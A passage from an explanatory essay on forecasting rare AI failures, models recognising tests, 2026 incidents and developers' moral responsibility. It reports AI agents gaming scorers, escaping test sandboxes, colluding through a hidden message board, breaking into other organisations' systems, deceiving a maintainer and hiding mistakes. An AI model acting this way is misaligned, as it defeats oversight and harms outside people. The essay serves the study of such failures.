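where C and k are numbers that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in their test set. Put more simply, if we write the probability as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. The table shows this with invented numbers, for which the factor is two thirds.

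| Out of this many requests, one exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6, or 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60 |

A developer with 1,000 test requests can measure the first two rows and calculate the other two. She would probably never have seen a harmful answer, since even her worst request produces one only about once in 10,000 tries. But she could forecast that one request among 100,000 will produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, which an attacker could easily exploit by repeating it. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

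To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these requests to forecast results in larger samples, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. When they used a sample of 900 to forecast the worst of 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were.

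A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true rate could be 1 in 100 when the forecast is 1 in 1,000. But the alternatives are worse. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest, underestimated the worst request 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter most because they make a model look safer than it is. The researchers also forecast how many requests would cross a level of danger that none in the sample had reached. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve was off by a factor of thousands.

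Failures can also add up even when no single request is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%. The researchers also forecast this total risk, but those forecasts were typically off by a larger factor, about 20.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on harmful tendencies as well as misuse. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice the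 more likely one. They admit that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in more open situations.

The method has been tested only up to about a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, far short of the billions that popular models receive. The researchers think it would extend further, but checking would be extremely expensive. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, but real attackers learn from their failures and change their approach.

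A deeper limitation is that the method relies on dangerous requests being extreme versions of ordinary ones, so that the worst requests in a small sample give some indication of worse ones. With Betley's model, if no request in the sample contains the hidden marker, even the ten highest probabilities may contain no trace of the behaviour. Developers can search for such triggers directly, for example by having a program repeatedly adjust a request to make a bad answer more likely. But Jones and colleagues warn that a search can miss behaviour by trying the wrong requests, and can also turn up failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them.

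### Endlessly many possible futures

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that more or better tests wouldn't solve the problem. In an essay for *Scientific American* in January 2025, he argued that a large language model can learn an enormous number of different functions, and that any finite set of tests is compatible with endlessly many of them. A model that is helpful in every test might always be helpful, or it might be helpful only until it controls the power grid. Both would have produced the same results so far, so he concludes that the tests can't show which one we have. He thinks looking inside the model doesn't help either, because researchers can only observe how its parts behave in the conditions they have examined.

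Arvan is right that the results don't logically rule out the second model, but the same is true of results in every empirical science. All past bridge inspections are compatible with the hypothesis that steel will lose its strength next week. We still use bridges because we have a well-supported account of why steel is strong, and nothing in it suggests that this will change next week. If a finite record could never favour one prediction over another, nobody could foresee anything, and the argument would apply no more to AI than to anything else.

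The number of hypotheses matters little if nearly all of them are arbitrary, so he would gain little by replying that a language model can do many more things than a bridge. A better reply would give a reason to think that a model behaves differently in tests. Unlike a steel girder, a language model can pick up on differences between a test and ordinary use. Betley's marker shows that training can make a model's behaviour depend on a detail of the request, and the late version of o3 kept or broke its promises according to what it had learned about its grader.

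The worrying hypothesis is that a model behaves well when it appears to be under test and less well otherwise. This hypothesis is not arbitrary like the endless others, and researchers can investigate it. They may find evidence for it in one model and against it in another, which Arvan's general argument would not lead us to expect.

### When a model suspects a test

There is now strong evidence that models often recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that in the institute's trials, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

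The model might have behaved just as well without suspecting a test, as an honest employee behaves the same with or without an inspection. But its suspicion greatly reduces what the tests can establish. If a developer runs 10,000 tests without a failure and the model suspects a test in 96% of them, only 400 show how it behaves without suspicion. If suspicion might make a difference, the upper limit on its failure rate in unsuspecting use rises from 3/10,000 to 3/400, or 0.75%. In 100 million such uses, that would allow 750,000 failures instead of 30,000. The 400 tests may also be unusual, since something kept the model from noticing that they were tests.

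More realistic tests would help, but researchers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to tell whether the tests are realistic enough. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues describe how Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of sampled episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was tracking its grader, although the model never mentioned the grader and nothing in the prompt referred to grading.

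The researchers avoided part of the problem by training o3 on what the grader preferred, which let them test its response without announcing the subject. If they had told o3 the preference in a prompt, it might have treated the statement as a test and given the answer it expected them to want. They show other models doing this. One picked the users' preference over the grader's and explained that graders would reward that choice.

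Researchers can also test a model by changing its internal representations. Højmark and colleagues mention that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Developers could similarly suppress internal signs that a model has recognised a test, then check whether it behaves worse. Worse behaviour would reveal a problem that ordinary testing would have missed. If the model behaves no worse, that is reassuring only to the extent that the developers found the right signs to suppress.

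In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to describe how auditing models before release and monitoring them afterwards might become harder. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

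Tests differ from real use even when a model does not suspect it is being tested, and the rate of failure depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real systems during security tests in four of about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. But three of the four came from an earlier search of only 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. The lower rate would badly mislead someone planning to give Claude internet access for security work.

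A limited release can narrow the gap between tests and use, because the requests come from real users. If a developer releases a model to a small group and finds no serious failure in a million uses, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3 failures per million uses, or up to 300 in 100 million similar uses. This works only if the developer can recognise failures when they happen. It is also unsuitable for harms that are intolerable even at small scale, such as a model helping somebody release a pathogen.

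### How much Anthropic's evidence could rule out

Developers have to combine all this evidence into a judgement about a particular model, and Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is one of the most detailed attempts. One of its main claims is that the models it covers are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning a dangerous tendency that runs through a model's behaviour without anyone having noticed it. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, the training these particular models received, and tests of the finished models. From each argument alone, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

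Several moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Suppose two kinds of check would each miss a dangerous tendency one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 100. But if a model that recognises tests can fool both, they might both miss it as often as one time in ten, in which case the second check adds nothing. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks, that some harmful tendencies might appear only in contexts that are hard to find, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

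METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

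Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed.

The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or evidence that its training had given the models good tendencies. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies are, and developers can test for the ability more directly than for the tendency. But scaling is meant to remove this kind of limit, so the reviewers' reason matters more for the future than their verdict. Once a model can carry out such a plan, the developer needs evidence about what it will do when it has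 the opportunity, and METR judged that Anthropic did not yet have enough of it.

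## What could developers have foreseen in the incidents of 2026?

METR's reviewers wanted better evidence about what models will do when they have the opportunity to cause harm. Some emerged in 2026, when AI agents taking security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) went beyond their test environments and, in some cases, broke into other organisations' systems. All three organisations have since published detailed accounts of these incidents, so we can compare what happened with what people knew beforehand.

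Developers may have been able to foresee some parts of an incident but not others. For example, a developer may know that agents cheat on tests but not how an agent will get out of a test environment. "Nobody expected this" could then be true only of the escape. Someone may also have seen a clear warning and done nothing about it.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

The largest incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities, and tried to keep them off the internet. The table lists the main events as OpenAI described them in a technical report on 26 August.

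| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, one agent tried to get round the block on internet access and failed. Others began leaving each other notes in a shared store of software. | OpenAI describes no response. |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission. | An internal team saw an agent using the notes, and some of the forbidden internet access. |
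| 26–27 June | Agents in a security test took control of the software store. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents made the store crash. | Staff found signs of a serious break-in, made repairs and restarted the tests. |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not know. |
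| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. |
| 19–21 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research network. | An alert led staff to the agents. They found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it on 21 July. |

OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchanging notes and using the internet without permission more than six weeks before the break-in. The people who handled the June alert also knew about the notes. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about this improvised message board or realise how much it mattered. When the tests restarted, the people in charge therefore lacked information that the company already had and that was enough to expect more trouble.

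OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary from the same day as the technical report, that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report says "could have" instead. The difference may matter in court, because "should have" is an admission that somebody ought to have responded earlier, not just that an earlier response was possible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quoted the milder wording.

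OpenAI also had a suitable monitoring system but wasn't using it in these tests. Before the incident, it monitored the written reasoning of agents in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. It later found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That finding applies to the August version, which OpenAI had improved using what it learned from the incident, so the July version might have given less notice. Still, the agents wrote fairly openly about what they were doing. One of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

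OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered less of the timeline, mainly 7 to 13 July. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Their remit excluded the earlier events in training and OpenAI's own handling of the incident, so they did not examine who saw what in May. But a company has little reason to claim falsely that it missed warnings.

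### Why the agents cheated

The agents' basic behaviour, reward hacking, has been a known problem for at least a decade. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI points to its own work from that time on an agent playing a boat-racing game. The agent kept collecting the same targets for points instead of finishing the course.

OpenAI had also foreseen the general danger that agents might reach systems they weren't supposed to. Its technical report lists unauthorised network activity among the risks that its test environment's controls were meant to prevent, but the company overestimated how well those controls would work.

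The test made cheating more likely. It had 898 tasks, and its creators had already suggested that some might be impossible. OpenAI later found 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that worked on a task longer were also more likely to join in. Before the test, OpenAI could have looked for tasks that no model had solved and given agents a way to stop.

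The same habits had been growing in training. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible, it found that the agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. Sometimes the probing worked and earned them a reward, which strengthened the habit. Anyone who had measured this during the run could have expected more of it, as with the growth of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3.

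Developers could have foreseen that the agents would cheat, but it would have been much harder to predict that they would break into another company, Hugging Face, because of a mistake about how they were scored. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. However, they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

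The agents also exploited software flaws that nobody had reported, so OpenAI couldn't have blocked these routes by installing the latest patches. But security engineers routinely assume that software has undiscovered flaws, which is why they try not to depend on a single barrier.

### Anthropic's search of its records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, of 141,006 test runs, which found three of the four incidents already mentioned. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the break-ins.

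An outside company, Irregular, had built all the tests in these incidents. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. Somebody could have caught this part of the failure by checking the connection before the tests began, without knowing anything about how Claude would behave.

In August Anthropic found the fourth incident in a batch of runs that its search had missed. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test prevented it from stopping, and it then broke into a real system that it took to be part of the exercise. This happened in January, months before the other three incidents, so Anthropic had a record of the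 problem in time to prevent them, but nobody had read it.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it mainly blamed the faulty set-up and said that Claude had believed everything was a simulation. On 9 September it withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It identified two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, or a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

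Some of the evidence came from replaying the incidents with changes. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation while it published harmful software on a real public site. When researchers made it clearer that the site was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but continued attacking at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the evidence piece by piece, without the earlier part of the task, were much more likely to identify the system as real.

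Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults. For example, it had reported that Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical. Yet Anthropic says its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real.

The problem was easy to find once somebody thought of the right test. Anthropic later built one based on the Mythos 5 incident, and the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. At that rate, five runs would almost certainly have revealed the problem. But monitoring might not have been enough. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic says the monitors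 it now uses to block actions as they happen reliably catch such behaviour.

### Open internet access at AISI

The agents at AISI did not need to escape, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise by seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

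AISI wrote that the behaviour occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against real people. But it admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. AISI therefore failed to update a forecast that may have been reasonable when it was first made.

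The failure is harder to excuse because the behaviour began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had responded to the same news on 23 July by starting its review and stopping all its cybersecurity tests. Four days isn't long for a public body to change its procedures, and AISI's agents, unlike OpenAI's, didn't break out of anything. Still, if agents would break out of a closed environment to attack a company, it was reasonable to worry about what they would do with an open connection.

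In October, AISI researchers published the results of replaying the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. So a developer can't rely on a model's answers about right and wrong to forecast what it will do during a task. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the original misconduct occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, so it was common enough for a fairly small trial to reveal.

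### Known behaviour, new routes and missed warnings

The table sorts the main elements of the incidents by what people could have known before each one.

| Organisation | Kind of behaviour already known | New in this case | Warning present but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cheating for a higher score | Unreported software flaws, and hundreds of separate agents working together | Notes and internet access seen in May, and the June alert |
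| Anthropic | Biased reasoning and recklessness, in milder forms | A test with no permitted solution and mixed signs of being real | The January break-in, which nobody had found in the records |
| AISI | Use of unintended routes to a goal | A sustained attempt to deceive real people, without any instruction to do so | The improvement in models since AISI accepted the risk, and OpenAI's announcement |

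In each case, the people responsible could have foreseen that an agent might cross a boundary to finish its task, but not whom it would harm or exactly how. They could have taken precautions without knowing those details. Monitoring can stop a test when an agent contacts any outside system, and developers can tell an agent which systems are off limits without listing possible victims.

All three organisations also seem to have worried less about tests than about models in use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large effort to strengthen the company's security from April onwards, which temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company says this work overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. Yet in security tests, developers remove safeguards and set agents to attack targets, often thousands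 of times.

### Allowing for hindsight

A fair objection is that people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told judged that ending more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

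Warnings are especially vulnerable to hindsight bias, because people remember the alert that came before an incident and forget the others. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which turned up only the four incidents it already knew about. With over two million flags for each incident, any single flag would have been a poor reason to expect a break-in beforehand. To judge OpenAI's decision in June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But the staff who made the decision had more evidence than the alert alone, since they had already traced it to agents that were using a message board and moving through the network.

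The best protection against hindsight is to give more weight to what people wrote or did before the outcome. The boat-racing example, Anthropic's earlier reports and OpenAI's controls on network access all came before the incidents. The rising rates of misconduct in training deserve less weight because OpenAI measured them only after it knew what to look for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents defying their users, leaving test environments or faking results. The article appeared after the Hugging Face incident, so the total may include cases from that summer.

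The Institute for Security and Technology gave a general warning in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which was online by late May. It argued that developers could not rely mainly on testing before release, and should release models in stages and monitor them live. The institute was right about monitoring, but its concern was that tests would miss what models do in use, not that the tests themselves would cause harm. Even a developer who took its advice might have left the tests unmonitored.

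The cooperation between agents at OpenAI is the strongest case for real surprise. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. People had long discussed whether AI systems might cooperate against their developers' wishes, but they had not seen separate agents do so on this scale.

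The agents' cooperation in July was less surprising than it would have been before May. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training in which it rewarded agents for working together through a tool built for that purpose. Before May, developers would have needed considerable insight to predict that agents without the tool would improvise one. By the end of May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent do this. In July, agents cooperated on a new scale, but in a basic form that OpenAI had already seen.

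OpenAI also describes the incident as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, agents that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. But these events were connected, because the impossible tasks kept many agents searching for help. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Small risks add up over that many agents, as they do over many requests. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a message board, at least one would almost certainly do so.

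### What OpenAI called unexpected in September

On 16 September OpenAI published six more reports of misconduct by its models, all from the previous six months. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* calls the behaviour "unexpected or concerning", and a case can be concerning without having surprised anyone.

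Language models have been making things up for as long as people have used them. It may still be hard to predict when a particular model will do so, or whether it will then hide the mistake. But a developer who gives a model important work can foresee that some of its results may be invented, and can have someone check them.

OpenAI plans to keep publishing such reports. This public, dated record of the kinds of misconduct developers already know about will make it easier to check a developer's later claim that nobody could have expected a similar case.

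## If some surprises are certain, are developers still morally responsible?

If scaling is bound to produce behaviour that nobody has seen before, a developer might say that she can't be blamed for it. She would be appealing to the two usual conditions for moral responsibility, knowledge and control. We don't blame a nurse who unknowingly injects the wrong drug because somebody at the factory switched the labels, or a driver who loses control of the car because of a sudden first heart attack.

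### Machines without a manual

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that neither condition holds for machines that learn. He starts with ordinary machines, for which responsibility depends on the operating manual. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If you burn your house down with one, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

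Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes as it learns. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the flow of passengers by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. Its maker must also allow some errors, because the lift can't learn by trial and error without them. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly held responsible for what they do. Society must either stop using them, which he calls "not a realistic option", or face a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for being responsible for it.

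In a footnote, Matthias admits that the maker can still make statistical predictions, such as that 97% of lifts will run within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses this because it doesn't guarantee that a lift will make no errors. But a maker who knows that lifts sometimes make errors while learning can add a rule that no passenger waits more than five minutes. The executive would then have made it to the meeting on time, even though nobody had foreseen that delay.

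Today's language models also differ from the lift because developers usually fix a model's parameters before release, so they can test the same model that people will use. An agent that keeps notes between sessions is closer to what Matthias had in mind, because its behaviour next week depends partly on what it encounters this week. He has become no more hopeful since 2004, saying in The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss".

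### From "some harm" to "this harm"

The inevitability claim seems to offer developers an even simpler excuse than Matthias's argument does.

1. Scaling is bound to produce some harmful behaviour that developers cannot foresee.
2. So the developers could not have foreseen this harm.
3. Nobody is responsible for a harm that they could not have foreseen.
4. So the developers are not responsible for this harm.

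Even if some surprises are certain, it doesn't follow that developers are excused when one happens. A publisher can be certain that a long book will contain some misprint that no proofreader catches, but this doesn't excuse a misprint in the title. Suppose AI systems cause 100 serious incidents in a year, and nobody could have foreseen five of them. The certainty of some surprises doesn't excuse the developers behind the other 95, and a developer who uses this excuse has to show that her incident is one of the five. OpenAI and Anthropic would have struggled to show this for their incidents in 2026, because both had earlier warnings in their own records.

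A better version of the excuse is that the developer could have foreseen any one of the harms, but not all of them. If a model could go wrong in 1,000 ways and she has time to investigate only 100, it would be unfair to blame her merely because she could have checked for the one that happened. We would have to ask whether she started with the most likely and most dangerous ones. We would also have to ask why she released the model with 900 unchecked, since a developer usually sets her own testing budget and release date.

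Whether developers are responsible for a harm depends partly on how precisely they must be able to foresee it. A landlord who ignores a rotten staircase can't know who will fall or which bone they will break, but we still blame him because he could foresee that somebody would fall. But "something will go wrong" is too vague a forecast, since it's true of almost everything people do. A reasonable test is whether the developer can use the forecast to decide what to do differently. "This agent may enter systems without permission" passes because the developer can cut off the agent's internet access.

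Even if surprises are unavoidable once a developer goes ahead, she can choose not to, so she also can't excuse herself by saying she had no control over them. Someone who rolls a die 100 times has only about a 1 in 80 million chance of never rolling a six, but nobody has to roll it. Similarly, the inevitability claim is at most about what will happen if people keep training larger models and releasing them.

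Developers themselves talk about the pace of AI development as a choice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* that Amodei of Anthropic called in September for a global slowdown, and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and other executives agreed. A single company has less control over that pace than all of them together, but it still decides what to train and release.

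### Knowing that you don't know

Developers who believe the inevitability claim can't say they had no idea a surprise might be coming. They are like a driver in thick fog who knows she can't see what is on the road ahead. If she keeps driving fast and hits a stranded car, it's no defence that she couldn't see it. A driver whose tyre bursts on a clear day because of a hidden flaw in the rubber is in a different position, since she had no reason to think she was missing anything.

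What developers should do about surprises depends on what they know. Sometimes they know the question but not the answer, such as whether an agent will stop when a security exercise has no permitted solution. They can find out by running that exercise somewhere safe. At other times they know only that their list of questions is incomplete. Before Betley's experiment, hardly any developers would have thought to ask whether training a model on insecure code affects its other answers.

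Nobody can test for a problem they haven't thought of, but some precautions work against many problems. A developer can release a model to a small group first, keep records of what it does, and make sure she can withdraw it quickly. Drug companies face the same difficulty. A trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 100,000, so they keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale and can withdraw it if necessary.

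A developer who skips these precautions can be responsible for harm that she couldn't have foreseen at release. Suppose a model has a completely new kind of fault, which harms ten people on the first day and 10,000 by the end of the month. Surprise may excuse the harm to the first ten, but not most of the rest if the developer would have noticed the fault within a day or two by monitoring the model.

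### Going back to an earlier decision

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but we still blame him because he was in control when he decided to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing. We might similarly trace an AI system's harm back to its developer's decision to train or release it.

An important difference between the two cases is that the drunk driver could foresee a crash when he started drinking. If the developer couldn't foresee the harm when she released the system, tracing the harm back to that decision doesn't establish that she is responsible. Releasing the system voluntarily isn't enough either. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, points out that people who freely choose an action don't thereby choose everything it causes.

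Porter treats the use of an autonomous system as a kind of delegation. She accepts that people who delegate to such a system sometimes don't know or control what it does, but argues that its harms are still attributable to them, meaning that it is right to judge them morally for what happened. On her account, they deserve blame only if they were careless or if their purpose didn't justify the risk they imposed on others.

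In one of Porter's examples, a robot in a care home helps an elderly man, Tom, to stand up. Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while somebody is mowing the lawn outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and hurt his shoulders and wrists. Nobody foresaw the robot's action or the injury, and Porter assumes that nobody was careless. On her account, the injury is attributable to those who designed the robot, those who approved it and those who decided to use it. Whether they are also to blame depends on whether helping residents to stand and sparing staff heavy work justified the risk.

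On Porter's account, a system's purpose matters even when its behaviour is a complete surprise. Suppose one company releases a model that helps doctors find tumours, and another an equally risky model that writes advertisements. If both companies take the same care and their models cause the same unforeseen injury, Porter could blame the advertising company but not the medical one.

Delegating a task may not make people quite as responsible for the outcome as Porter's argument needs. If you hire a courier with a spotless record and he robs a customer, you may have to explain why you hired him, but people will mostly blame the courier. Nobody can sensibly blame today's AI systems in this way, which is why Matthias sees a responsibility gap. Porter could reply that because the AI can't be blamed, more of the responsibility stays with the people who delegated.

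However, we don't need a special theory of delegation to trace harm to a developer who believes the inevitability claim. When she releases the model, she knows that it will do something unexpected and that this could hurt people. She knows less about the risk than the drunk driver knows about his chances of crashing. But if she releases it without precautions against surprises, she does so knowingly, and we can trace some of the harm to that decision.

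### Too many responsible people

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. He uses "responsible" to mean answerable, so that victims can rightly ask you to explain and justify what you did. In his view, you are answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if you caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

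Kiener takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would insult the child's parents if he told them that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, even if he can say only that he was careful and it wasn't enough.

More than one person can be answerable for a self-driving car crash. In Kiener's example, Carol's software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has bought tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable because both contributed and both had a duty to guard against crashes. So are any testers, regulators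 or managers who contributed, and no one is excused because others contributed too.

Kiener admits that victims can't question everyone and that it would be unfair to pick a few people arbitrarily. He suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer to take responsibility. But with large AI models, the same company often trains and tests the model, decides when to release it and earns money from it, so it isn't arbitrary to question that company first.

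Kiener's account is also useful against a developer who says that a competitor would have released a similar model anyway. In another version of the car story, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up, but if it hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same. Kiener holds only Dan answerable, because Carol's fault played no part in the crash. By the same reasoning, a company must answer for the harm its model does, even if a competitor's model would have done the same harm a month later. The company can still argue that it was right to go ahead because stopping alone would have changed nothing, but then it has to defend that decision.

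Kiener's account is less helpful when the kind of harm is new. Lorry drivers have a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians because everybody knows lorries can do this. If a model causes a kind of harm that nobody has imagined, it's unclear whether anyone had a duty to guard against it, so his condition doesn't settle whether anyone is answerable.

Some critics object that being answerable isn't the same as being to blame, so a gap in responsibility remains. Kiener replies that these critics need to explain why, unless an investigation finds someone at fault, we would still want blame once people have to answer to those they harm. One reason is that explaining is easy, so a company that only ever has to explain itself may not take much more care next time.

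### When nobody is to blame

Still, people who argue that there is a responsibility gap are right about some cases. A developer might build a model for a good reason, test it for a year, release it to a small group and watch it closely. The model might then cause a kind of harm that nobody had ever described, too fast for anyone to stop. It would be unfair to blame the developer, because any careful person in her position would have done the same.

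Accidents for which nobody is responsible happened long before AI. Matthias describes a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute radio delay and a sandstorm blocking the view. When the vehicle falls into a hole, Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society shares the cost, as it does with other accidents through taxes and insurance. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common. But not every incident adds another such case, because a kind of harm is new only the first time it happens. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, no developer can call a joint attack by agents unimaginable.

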